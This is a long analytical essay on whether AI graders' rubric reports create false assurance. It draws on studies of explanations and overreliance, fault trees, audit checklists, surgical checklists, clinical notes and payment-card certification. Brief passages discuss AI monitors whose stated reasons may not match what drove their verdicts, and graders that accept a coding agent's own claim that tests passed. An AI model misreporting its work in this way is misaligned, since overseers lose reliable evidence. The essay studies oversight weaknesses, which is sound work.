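Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations fail to reduce overreliance in many experiments because checking them takes as much effort as doing the task. A reader may then reasonably check nothing. On this view, an explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes an error quicker to find.

Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes experiments in which online workers had to find a maze's correct exit with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw its route, shown as turn-by-turn directions, a red line, a red line that stopped when it hit a wall, or a line that changed from red to blue when it hit a wall.

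The written directions didn't reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty, since following them was as much work as solving the maze. Highlighted routes that showed a collision with a wall did reduce it, especially in the hardest mazes and when the colour changed. In easy mazes no explanation reduced overreliance, because people could find the exit just as quickly themselves. In a separate experiment, overreliance also fell when workers could earn a bonus for correct answers, so people check more when they have more to gain from it.

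A grader's reasons can work like either the directions or the red line. For example, a grader wrongly passed the thyroid answer that said only to "be careful with supplements". If the reason is "the answer gives appropriate guidance on interactions", the pharmacist still has to search the text. If the reason quotes the four words, the pharmacist can see at once that they don't mention calcium, iron or four hours. Autorubric's requirement to cite text from the submission helps with this.

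Quotations can't help reviewers catch an error that no criterion covers. Each reason in a report belongs to a criterion, so if no criterion concerns the dose, no reason will quote "5 milligrams". Easily checked reasons might even make things worse, if a reviewer who has confirmed twelve quotations feels that they have checked the whole answer. The maze explanations didn't have this limitation, because each covered the AI's whole route up to the wall.

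Even an accurate quotation may not show what led the grader to its verdict. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tested whether the three factors a model named as most important were the ones that most changed its output when researchers intervened on them. Across eight models from three companies, the match was partial and inconsistent. In a task where models monitored prompts for risk, the category they cited most often was not the one with the strongest measured influence. The paper recommends treating such explanations as claims to test. A reviewer can check a quotation in a few seconds, but can't check an account of how the grader weighed the evidence.

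There is also evidence that explanations can improve domain experts' results in real jobs (*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, 2024). By Vasconcelos and colleagues' reasoning, experts should gain most because they can tell a good explanation from a bad one without much extra work.

### The effect of the format itself

Screeners at MIT Solve saw five separate verdicts in both AI conditions, so the experiment can show what reasons add to an itemised report, but not what itemising adds. Some of the 19-point rise in agreement when screeners saw verdicts without reasons may be due to the neat list, and some would surely have occurred if GPT-4 had given one overall "pass" or "fail".

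*From Text to Trust* (2025) comes closer to a test of layout. In a randomised experiment, a language model analysed how each feature of a case might have contributed to an AI's recommendation. Some participants saw the analyses one after another, and others saw them all at once. Neither presentation significantly improved their decisions, so an item-by-item breakdown doesn't guarantee better judgement. However, adding a breakdown changes the information as well as the layout, and the lack of improvement doesn't show that the breakdown made people overconfident.

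The maze experiments provide the clearest evidence that an explanation's form matters even when its content barely changes. Written directions and a highlighted line describe the same route, but only highlighting reduced overreliance, because it made the AI's mistake visible in the maze itself. A table of passes makes the verdicts easy to scan without making anything in the answer easier to see, so there is no reason to expect it to reduce overreliance.

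Rubric reports might also persuade people by addressing the reader's own standards. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, warn that explanations matched to a person's decision criteria can steer that person, especially when they are inaccurate but plausible. When a hospital writes a rubric and an AI grader fills it in, every line of the report covers something the hospital has already said is important.

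None of the experiments above tested the effect of format directly, though doing so would be fairly simple. Researchers could give pharmacists the thyroid answer with a twelve-line table, a paragraph containing the same twelve judgements, or the single word "pass", and count how many in each group notice the dose.

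## Experiments with fault trees and auditors' checklists

Even a list written by a person can narrow what people think about. Psychologists first showed this with fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to break a possible failure down into its causes. Accounting researchers later found related problems with fraud checklists, though their results are more mixed.

### The car that wouldn't start

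In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused.

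Of the 148 students, 93 saw the full tree. The others saw one of two "pruned" trees, each missing three branches. Leaving a cause such as a flat battery off the tree doesn't change how often it delays trips, so students with a pruned tree should have put those delays under "all other problems". The table shows the average estimates as percentages of all delays.

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
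| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | missing |
| Starting system | 19.5 | missing | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | missing |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | missing | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | missing |
| Mischief | 5.1 | missing | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "All other" with full adjustment | | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The branches missing from the first pruned tree accounted for 39 percentage points on the full tree, but "all other problems" rose by only about 6. The students had moved roughly 16% of the missing probability to "all other problems", where it belonged. With the second pruned tree, they moved 28%. They assigned the rest to the branches still shown.

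The experimenters told every group in the instructions that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. So a note at the end of an AI grader's report that the rubric may be incomplete would probably do little to prevent false assurance.

Mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience also adjusted too little. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the first pruned tree. The second group should have attributed 44.1% of delays to "all other problems" but attributed only 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability to "all other problems" and the students moved only 16%, although the groups of mechanics were small.

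A second study repeated these findings and added one that matters more for false assurance. People who saw a pruned tree, with some causes left out, judged starting failures overall to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did.

These results show that people's estimates depend on what the list happens to include. They don't show which tree led to more accurate estimates, because the comparison was between groups and not with records of real breakdowns.

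The results can be applied, very roughly, to the earlier example of 1,000 medical answers, where the rubric covered half of the 200 serious errors and 13% of all-pass answers contained a serious error. Suppose a reader knows how common serious errors are and how good the grader is, but allows for uncovered errors only as well as the students with the first pruned tree did. This reader would think that 16 serious errors were uncovered, instead of 100, and would estimate the risk of a serious error after an all-pass report at about 5%. A reader who did as well as the mechanics would estimate it at about 7%.

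### Why people adjusted too little

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is availability, meaning that people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and causes missing from the page come to mind less easily. The second is ambiguity. Someone who thinks of a loose wire might count it under "battery" on a pruned tree and under "ignition system" on the full one, so it never reaches "all other problems". The third is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included every important cause, so anything missing must be rare.

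To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied the cover story's credibility and separately examined which causes people could think of and how they sorted them into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it when causes or categories were unclear, but credibility explained none of the shortfall.

Credibility could matter more with AI graders than it did in the fault-tree experiment. A pharmacist who knows that physicians wrote the rubric has some reason to think it includes the worst dangers, whereas nobody had told the students that expert mechanics drew their tree. The pharmacist's inference would be partly right, which makes it harder to resist.

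In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) offer a rival explanation based on how a list divides up the possibilities. They argue that people start by giving every listed category equal probability and then adjust too little towards what they believe. Five studies supported this. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but top experts in decision analysis also showed it. Later experiments in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same pattern when people without special training could give a lower and an upper probability, so letting people express uncertainty doesn't remove the bias.

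Fox and Clemen say that the earlier explanations can't fully account for this bias, but their own explanation doesn't seem to fully account for the car experiment either. On the full tree, equal shares would put four-sevenths of the delays (57%) in the four categories that the first pruned tree merges into "all other problems". On the pruned tree, that merged category is one of four, so it would get 25%. If people's estimates blend equal shares with their real beliefs, the way the list is divided can produce a gap of at most 32 points, and only when people ignore their beliefs completely. The students' gaps were 33 and 38 points, and they clearly weren't ignoring their beliefs, since they blamed the battery far more often than mischief. Both explanations are probably partly right.

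The two explanations have different implications for a rubric. If the problem is availability, a reader of the thyroid report is unlikely to think of the dose because no line mentions it. If the problem is how the categories are divided, a rubric with nine lines on communication and one on safety may lead the reader to expect most errors to be in communication.

Both results fit a more general theory from Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. A possibility seems more likely when its parts are spelled out, and less likely when the parts of its alternative are. An all-pass report lists twelve ways in which the answer is good and at most one vague alternative, "something else is wrong". Tversky and Koehler found a weaker effect when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities, so it might help to ask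 a reviewer how many of 100 such answers contain a serious error. But the students in the car experiment were already thinking in delays per 100 and still adjusted far too little.

### Red flags in auditing

Auditors must estimate the risk that a client's accounts contain a deliberate misstatement large enough to matter. Many firms give them a checklist of warning signs, or "red flags", such as heavy debt or a board controlled by one family, so that nobody forgets an important one.

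Pincus (1989) asked auditors to judge the risk of fraud with or without a red-flags questionnaire. According to Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, the questionnaire made no significant difference in a case without fraud, but in a case with fraud, auditors who used it rated the risk lower than those who didn't.

Pincus offered two possible reasons for the lower ratings. Auditors with the questionnaire may have considered fewer of the relevant signs, the same kind of narrowing as in the car experiment. Or they may have considered a balanced mixture of good, neutral and bad signs, while the unaided auditors concentrated on the bad ones. In that case the questionnaire would have widened their attention, and the harmless answers would have diluted the worrying ones. The ratings alone can't show which reason is right.

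Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a real fraud case from the files of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The auditors assessed the risk, with or without a standard checklist, and then designed tests for fraud, with or without a standard audit programme (a ready-made list of tests). The study judged their tests against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated.

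Again the auditors with the checklist rated the risk lower. Those with the standard programme designed less effective tests and were no more willing to consult a fraud specialist. The result for the programme is the clearest sign of narrowing in the auditing experiments, because it shows what the auditors chose to look for and not just how they rated the risk. The ready-made list of usual tests presumably drew attention away from the less usual ones that this fraud required.

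Auditors who rated the risk higher did not design better tests, but they were more inclined to call in a specialist. If a checklist lowers the perceived risk, it may mean that nobody asks for a second opinion. AI reports could have the same effect in organisations that send only doubtful cases to an expert.

### One serious sign among harmless facts

Wood more directly tested dilution, the tendency of irrelevant information to weaken the effect of relevant information on a judgement. If a company's managers earn large bonuses for meeting aggressive sales targets, an auditor should worry about fraud. Learning that the company has also cut one of its 11 holidays should not change that, but in several earlier studies irrelevant facts like this made auditors less worried.

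The usual explanation is that auditors compare the client with a mental picture of a fraudulent company. They are reassured by anything that doesn't match the picture, even if it has no bearing on fraud. Wood suspected that a list of red flags would encourage this, since the list is more or less that picture written down.

The participants were 140 senior auditors (a fairly junior supervising grade) from the four largest accounting firms, with just over three years' experience on average. They read about an invented textbook publisher with either a high or a low risk of fraud. For half of them, the description included six facts that partners and managers had rated as irrelevant. Half of the participants also filled in a checklist of 19 red flags, ticking "yes" or "no" for each. Everyone then rated how likely fraud was compared with a typical client, on a scale from 0 to 9.

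| Risk of fraud | Facts in the description | With checklist | Without checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Relevant only | 5.58 | 5.61 |
| Low | Relevant and irrelevant | 4.82 | 5.37 |
| High | Relevant only | 7.00 | 6.07 |
| High | Relevant and irrelevant | 6.50 | 6.60 |

Averaged over the two kinds of client, the irrelevant facts lowered the ratings of auditors with the checklist by 0.63 points. They raised the ratings of auditors without it by 0.15, which is practically no change. When Wood asked afterwards how much the six facts mattered, the auditors mostly said not at all, so people can apparently be reassured by a fact that they know is irrelevant.

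The evidence is not strong. The difference between the two groups was significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.040), and a two-tailed test would have given about 0.08. For the high-risk client, about half of the difference arose because irrelevant facts happened to raise the ratings of auditors without a checklist. Auditors without a checklist also showed no dilution, which conflicts with the earlier studies, where they did.

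The table doesn't clearly support Wood's conclusion that the checklist impaired judgement even for the high-risk client. When irrelevant facts were included, auditors with the checklist rated that client 6.50, almost the same as the 6.60 from auditors without it. With relevant facts only, they rated it 7.00, well above 6.07, which is the opposite of what Pincus found. Auditors with the checklist also separated the two clients better, by 1.42 points instead of 0.46 with relevant facts only, and by 1.68 instead of 1.23 with both kinds. With 15 to 20 auditors in each group, that advantage could be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't show that auditors do better without a checklist.

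The irrelevant facts were in the description of the company, not on the checklist. A "no" on the checklist is relevant, because the absence of a real warning sign is some evidence against fraud and should lower the estimate a little. Auditors make a mistake only if they let many of these weak reassurances offset one strong warning too much. To test for that, researchers would have to keep one serious red flag fixed and vary the number of "no" answers, which none of these experiments did.

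Dilution can easily occur when people read AI graders' reports. If the thyroid answer never mentioned chest pain, its report would show one fail among eleven passes. The passes for plain language and forgotten tablets don't show whether the patient would seek help in an emergency, but they may make the fail look minor. The scoring formula has a similar effect when easy points make up for a missed decision, but dilution happens in the reader's judgement and could occur even if the report gave no total.

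A report in which every check passes could weaken a doubt that the reviewer already has, even though it contains no failed check for the passes to dilute. For example, a pharmacist who pauses at "5 milligrams" and then sees twelve passes may decide that the dose must be all right.

### When a list helps

*Reliance on Decision Aids* (Eining, Jones and Loebbecke, 1997) compared four groups of auditors assessing the risk of management fraud. One group had no aid, one used a checklist, one used a statistical model that suggested an assessment, and one used an expert system, a program designed to involve the user more closely in reaching an assessment. Auditors with the expert system were best at telling different levels of risk apart, and they also chose more consistent audit actions afterwards. Those with the statistical model came next, ahead of the checklist users and the unaided auditors.

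This fits Dawes's case for combining judgements by rule. A checklist helps auditors notice warning signs, which they could already do fairly well, but leaves them to combine the signs themselves. An AI grader's report is more like the statistical model in that it combines the verdicts. But the model suggests a level of risk for the whole client, which is what the auditor wants to know, while a rubric score covers only the criteria.

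Discussion may also make a list more useful. *The impact of groups and decision aid reliance on fraud risk assessment* (Alon and Dwyer, 2010) found that groups who used a list of fraud risk factors made better decisions even though they relied on it less. Members may have used the list as a starting point and then suggested risks it didn't include. In the flight simulator, however, working in pairs didn't reduce errors, so having a partner isn't enough by itself.

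Simon's 2008 dissertation, *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, supports the same conclusion. Auditors identified more of the relevant fraud risks when a prompt asked them to connect the red flags, and the results of their checks on the figures, to what the client's managers were trying to achieve. For example, a manager who needs to meet a sales target has a reason to invent sales. Unlike ticking "yes" beside "aggressive sales targets", considering that motive leads an auditor to particular records.

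### Filling in a list and receiving one

The auditors with checklists filled them in themselves. To tick "yes" or "no" for each of 19 red flags, they had to search the description of the company. They took 26 minutes, compared with 23 for auditors without the checklist. The reader of an AI grader's report receives a completed list and can approve the answer without opening it. This difference probably makes narrowing worse, because someone who has to search a text for calcium and iron may notice a wrong dose along the way.

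The opposite is also possible. People who have filled in a form may feel committed to their answers, while a reader who didn't fill it in may find them easier to doubt. Wood suggests having a senior auditor complete the checklist and a manager make the judgement. The suggestion relies on an earlier study in which irrelevant facts swayed senior auditors but not partners or experienced managers. But those partners and managers had read about the client themselves, so the study doesn't show that they would do equally well with only a completed form.

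The car experiment is closer to an AI report in this respect, since the students and mechanics received a tree that someone else had drawn. However, they had no car to inspect, whereas a reviewer can read the answer being graded. The 16% and 41% therefore better indicate how people judge a report on its own than how many errors a reviewer would miss after reading the answer.

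## Field studies comparing completed forms with what was done

A completed form in a hospital or company may not describe what people did. A few researchers have checked, by filming operations, shadowing doctors, or ordering security certificates for a website that they had deliberately made unsafe. They found three kinds of gap between the form and the facts, and each has a counterpart in AI grading:

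- Someone ticks a box for a step that nobody took. This corresponds to a false pass.
- People take the step but defeat its purpose, for example by counting surgical sponges long before the surgeon closes the wound. The tick is accurate. An AI grader whose criterion asked only for a count would be right to pass it, so the problem is an uncovered error. Rubber-stamping is similar, because the reviewer signs without doing the examination that the signature stands for.
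- The standard leaves out a danger, so people can follow it perfectly and still be at risk. This is an uncovered error too.

### Surgical checklists in eight hospitals and across Ontario

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterwards, in eight hospitals from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Deaths fell by nearly half and complications by more than a third.

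Ontario's hospitals adopted similar checklists between 2008 and 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before adoption with three months after at 101 hospitals, with over 100,000 procedures in each period. It found no significant change in deaths or complications.

| Hospitals | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
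| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haynes, all eight | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Haynes, four in high-income countries | 0.9% | 0.6% | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Ontario, 101 | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Sample size doesn't explain the difference in complications. Urbach and colleagues' 95% confidence interval runs from a 10% reduction to a 3% increase, which excludes anything like the 31% fall at Haynes's high-income hospitals. For deaths, the interval is wider and runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. At the old rate, about 750 patients would have died in the second period, so a 20% reduction would mean 150 lives saved in three months. The Ontario result therefore leaves room for a benefit that any hospital would want. (The fall in deaths at Haynes's high-income hospitals wasn't statistically significant either.)

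Ontario's patients also had safer operations, so there was less harm for a checklist to prevent. About 60% of Ontario's procedures were day cases and a fifth were eye operations, while only about 10% of Haynes's patients had outpatient procedures.

Critics of the Ontario study have mostly objected to how the hospitals introduced the checklist. Each hospital in Haynes's study had a local leader, support from management and feedback on where it had been falling short. In Ontario, by contrast, the government would publish hospitals' compliance figures from July 2010. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the objections, including that Ontario's staff had no formal training and that most hospitals used the WHO checklist unmodified.

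Urbach and colleagues' data don't fit those two objections well. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 reported an educational programme or other special effort. Ninety-two hospitals sent in their checklist, and of these, 79 used a Canadian version and only four used the WHO's. The critics may still be partly right, since an educational programme can be a leaflet and only nine hospitals had written their own checklist.

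The other objection is that staff may not have used the checklist as reported. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* covers an editorial about the study, written by Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health. The reported figures are also from the first half of 2013, roughly two years after the last operations in the comparison, so they don't show what staff did during the months compared.

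A rough calculation can assume that the checklist prevents 31% of complications when a team uses it properly and none when it doesn't. Poor use could then explain the Ontario result only if teams used the checklist properly in at most about a third of operations, because the Ontario interval allows an overall reduction of no more than 10%. That share is low but not absurd, since even in Haynes's own hospitals, where researchers were watching, only 56.7% of patients received all six basic safety measures that the study tracked, up from 34.2% before the checklist.

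Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals that carried on without a checklist. In such before-and-after comparisons, the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time are mixed in with the effect of the checklist, and a change for the worse can hide a real benefit. Similarly, if an organisation starts using an AI grader and switches to a better chatbot in the same month, it can't tell how much of a later drop in complaints is due to the grader.

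### Ticks and video in a Danish operating theatre

Møller and colleagues compared video and sound recordings of 45 gynaecological operations with the checklists in the patients' electronic records. The operations took place in 2021 in one operating theatre at Copenhagen University Hospital. The hospital's version of the checklist has 28 items, which a nurse ticks on a computer. The researchers counted an item as done if someone said it aloud at the right stage of the operation.

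Nurses had ticked 89% of the items on average, and the researchers heard 47%. The gap had several causes, as a few items show.

| Item | Ticked in the record | Heard at the right stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Procedure verified before incision | 100% | 100% |
| Team members introduced | 96% | 7% |
| Pulse oximeter checked | 80% | 2% |
| Risk of major blood loss | 69% | 4% |
| Needles, instruments and sponges counted | 100% | 42% |

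(The last row covers only operations with a final check, which nurses recorded for 42 and the researchers observed in 36.)

Introductions are the item most likely to have been ticked without being done, because people can't introduce themselves silently, though some may have done so earlier in the day. Staff did check the oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, but without telling anyone. In every operation they counted the sponges and confirmed the count aloud, but often more than ten minutes before the surgeon closed the wound, so a sponge could still go missing after the count.

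The staff therefore did more of the work than the 47% suggests. But the checklist is supposed to make everyone in the room aware of the same facts, which silent checks can't do. The typical team spent about 40 seconds on the eight-item check before incision. Across the three stages, on average about a quarter of the people present were busy with something else.

For some items, a tick gave almost no information about whether anyone had raised the matter. Møller and colleagues report how often nurses ticked each item, how often the researchers heard it raised, and how often the two sources agreed. The next table is calculated from those figures and covers three items that nurses quite often left blank.

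| Item | Heard when ticked | Heard when left blank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of aspiration | 21 of 31 operations | 9 of 14 |
| Risk of airway problems | 11 of 32 | 4 of 13 |
| Need for antibiotics | 3 of 31 | 2 of 14 |

Teams talked about these risks about as often when the box was blank as when it was ticked. The numbers are small, but there should have been a clear difference if the ticks were useful. Other boxes were even less informative because nurses ticked them every time. At the first stage, they ticked "verification of surgical site" in all 45 operations, but the researchers heard it in 21. Ontario's compliance figures have the same weakness. They are 99% or 100% almost everywhere, so they can't be used to identify the hospitals where the checklist is a formality.

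An AI grader relies on the same kind of tick if it judges a coding agent by the agent's own statement that all tests passed. It then has no better evidence than someone who reads the nurse's record. Reading the test log would give it evidence closer to the researchers' video.

The Danish study covers one theatre, and the staff had agreed to the recording, which may have made them more careful than usual. It also can't show that unspoken items harmed anyone. Møller and colleagues cite research that links better use of the checklist to better outcomes, but a team that runs a checklist well probably does many other things well too. Reported use is also in doubt in Colorado, where hospitals said the checklist was standard practice but a statewide survey found inconsistent use. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) also found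 that compliance fell short, based on direct observation at ten hospitals.

### Examinations in doctors' notes

A doctor's notes on a patient usually include a "review of systems", a set of questions about symptoms in up to 14 parts of the body, and the findings of a physical examination. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared both with what doctors did. Observers shadowed nine licensed trainees in emergency medicine through 180 consultations at two American teaching hospitals and recorded the audio. The doctors believed the study was about how they took histories and examined patients, and learned its real purpose only afterwards. Three other trainees then withdrew, citing privacy.

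| Part of the notes | Body systems documented | Confirmed by observation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about symptoms | 1,961 | 755 (38.5%) |
| The same, without blanket statements | 1,304 | 707 (54.2%) |
| Physical examination, where observers could check it | 1,429 | 760 (53.2%) |

Doctors used a blanket statement, such as "all other systems negative", in more than half of the notes. Berdahl and colleagues took it to mean that the doctor had asked about all 14 systems, but in those consultations doctors typically asked about five.

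Software makes such notes easy to write, because a template can fill in normal findings for the whole body, which the doctor then edits wherever something is wrong. If the doctor neither examines the patient's ears nor deletes the line about them, the note describes normal ears. Since 1995, American payment rules had also encouraged long notes by tying doctors' pay to what they documented. Berdahl and colleagues suspected templates but couldn't test their effect. Documentation was about equally accurate with and without a scribe (an assistant who writes the notes). However, one hospital almost always used scribes and the other never did, so other differences between the hospitals could have hidden an effect.

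AI graders can produce the equivalent of a default normal finding. On the two lines of the thyroid rubric that describe faults, a grader that didn't check for them would return the same pass as one that checked carefully and found none. Requiring a quotation doesn't help, because there is no text to quote when a fault is absent.

The unconfirmed entries were mostly for examinations of parts of the body that had little to do with the patient's complaint. For patients with abdominal or urinary problems, observers couldn't confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region (5%) and 27 of 33 examinations of the ear, nose and throat (82%). For patients with chest pain or shortness of breath, the figures were 11% for the heart and lungs and 85% for the ear, nose and throat.

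The notes are less alarming than the 53% suggests, since doctors usually did examine what mattered most. But a documented examination is most useful to a later reader when it concerns something nobody suspected at the time, and observers could confirm those entries least often. If AI graders likewise check the main point of an answer more carefully than its side issues, their average accuracy over all criteria would overstate how far a reader can trust a pass on a side issue.

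Observers may have missed some examinations, because most of the observers were undergraduates and a doctor might have returned to a patient without them. Berdahl and colleagues tried to err in the doctors' favour by counting symptoms in the way that gave the most systems discussed and the fewest documented. The study didn't follow the patients afterwards, so it can't show whether anyone was harmed because a note described an examination that hadn't taken place.

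### A security certificate for an unsafe shop

Online shops that handle payment cards must meet the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS. Every three months, a commercial scanner probes the shop's website from outside, and the shop answers a questionnaire about its own practices. Only large merchants also need an on-site audit. For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020), Rahaman, Wang and Yao built a shop with 35 security flaws, 29 of which an outside scan could in principle find, and hired six scanning services to certify it.

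Researchers let each scanner examine a shop with every flaw in place, fixed only what the scanner required, and ordered another scan, repeating this until the shop passed. Every scanner certified the shop while it still had serious flaws.

| Scanner | Approved by the industry's council | Price | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
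| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 (shared technology) | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

Some flaws remained because the scanners missed them, which corresponds to a false pass. Each scanner sent between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, but none detected that the shop sent customers' login details over an unencrypted connection, or found the two places where an attacker could slip commands to the database through a login form.

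Other flaws remained even though the scanners had found them. All six scanners detected that the shop's database was reachable from the open internet, which the scanning guidelines treat as grounds for failure, but only two required a fix. The other four listed it as minor and issued the certificate. An AI grader's report could hide a problem in the same way if the pass mark for the total were low enough. A reader who saw only "certified" or "passed" would not know that the tool had caught the error. According to the body of the paper, five of the six scanners broke the guidelines, but according to the abstract, none fully complied.

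No outside scan could detect the remaining six flaws, which included storing customers' card numbers and staff passwords in readable form. For these, the industry relies on the shop's own answers to the questionnaire. Rahaman and colleagues judged that a scanner could check the answers to 31 of the 340 questions in the most comprehensive version.

This experiment resembles AI grading more closely than the medical studies do, because an automated tool judged work with known errors and its verdict led directly to approval. It used the same method as the tests with planted errors, but with paid commercial services and a real certificate. One likely difference is the incentive, since the shop pays for the scan and, as Rahaman and colleagues point out, a strict scanner may lose customers. A company that chooses the AI grader for its own product has a similar reason to prefer a lenient one.

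To see whether real shops had such flaws, Rahaman and colleagues scanned 1,203 websites that take card payments, using their own gentler tool with 17 checks. They found that 86% of the sites had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. This is weaker evidence about certificates than the test shop is, because the researchers assumed, but couldn't confirm, that most of the sites had passed a scan. Much of the 86% also comes from one medium-severity fault, a missing check on program code loaded from other websites, which affected 63% of the sites. More serious problems were less common. For example, 14% of the sites sent sensitive information without encryption.

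### Security problems under full compliance

Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) asked in *Compliance Cautions* what could still go wrong if an organisation did everything a standard required. At least three experienced security researchers read each of three American standards line by line. One standard protects federal tax information, one covers payment cards, and one covers part of the electricity grid's security. The researchers found 148 problems, and four outside experts then judged 49 of them.

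| Standard | Requirements | Problems found | Judged by experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax information | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electricity grid | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

"Confirmed" means an expert had seen the problem, or its consequences, in a real organisation. The experts judged most of the high-risk problems but only a sample of the others, so the confirmation rate of 36 out of 49 may not hold for all 148 problems. Stevens and colleagues rated 60 of the 148 as low risk.

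Many of the problems were dangers that the standards didn't mention. The tax standard let technicians restore a system from a backup after a break-in without checking whether the intruder had tampered with the backup too. The payment-card standard didn't count passwords as sensitive authentication data, although a thief can use them to reach card numbers. These are uncovered errors, like the wrong dose in the thyroid example, and having 851 requirements didn't prevent them.

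A few requirements were harmful in themselves. The tax standard required users to change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down. The payment-card standard prescribed extra audit checks only for organisations that had certain optional safeguards, so an organisation could avoid the risk of failing those checks by not having the safeguards. The expert on the electricity standard also worried that companies could be fined for weaknesses they had found and reported themselves, which gives them a reason not to look. A rubric can create the same incentive if it takes points off only for errors disclosed in the answer.

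All four experts had seen auditors use these standards as line-by-line checklists, though officials often reply that nobody meant them that way. The New York City agency that took part had spent about four months preparing for its last tax-data inspection. An auditor told the researchers that organisations often put off repairs, then assign one or two people to them full time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. The system is then safe on the day of the audit but perhaps not for most of the year.

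An organisation that fully complies with a flawed standard can still be secure if it does more than the standard requires. The New York experts rejected one problem because their agency always encrypted whole tax records, which the standard didn't require. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, studied organisations that add their own measures to fill gaps in compliance programmes. The 148 problems in the original study are therefore places where the standard gives no protection, and that study didn't count how many led to a break-in.

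### Changes since the security studies

Both studies led to some changes. Stevens and colleagues learned that the drafters of version 4 of the payment-card standard had already adopted one of their recommendations, to apply its protections to an organisation's whole network instead of only the part that holds card data. Version 4 has since replaced the versions that both studies used. Nine attempts to contact the tax authority produced only automated messages. None of the three standards had a permanent channel for reporting weaknesses in the standard, and the agencies that catalogue software vulnerabilities said documents were outside their scope.

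The payment-card council passed Rahaman and colleagues' results to the companies that run its approval tests for scanners. It said it regularly warns or removes scanners after customer complaints, and changes its tests to stop scanners from learning them. Both measures are sensible, and a company that tests its AI grader on the same planted errors every year could likewise start changing them. Finding out whether scanners now catch more would take a new test with a deliberately flawed shop.

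*“Belt and suspenders” or “just red tape”?*, by Mandal, Ami and colleagues, describes the spread of the same model of certification to apps that control internet-connected devices. Licensed laboratories certify these products on behalf of regulators and, in effect, consumers. A buyer who sees the certificate has even less chance than a bank or a hospital manager of finding out what the laboratory checked.

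## Investigations of reports accepted without real checking

The field studies showed that completed forms can be wrong, but they showed little about why people accept them. Investigators of a single failure can learn more about this because they can ask who signed, what the signers had read and what they stood to gain. The facts about the British Nimrod aircraft come mostly from an official inquiry. The accusations against the compliance company Delve are anonymous and disputed. The reporting on the insurer Cigna relies on internal documents and former employees whose account Cigna rejects.

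### The safety case for the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated for two years and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before. In a speech to the oil and gas industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave defines a safety case in the usual way, as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers make that argument by identifying the hazards that could cause an accident, assessing each one and showing how it is controlled. The list of hazards is rather like a rubric,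 except that the engineers also have to find the hazards.

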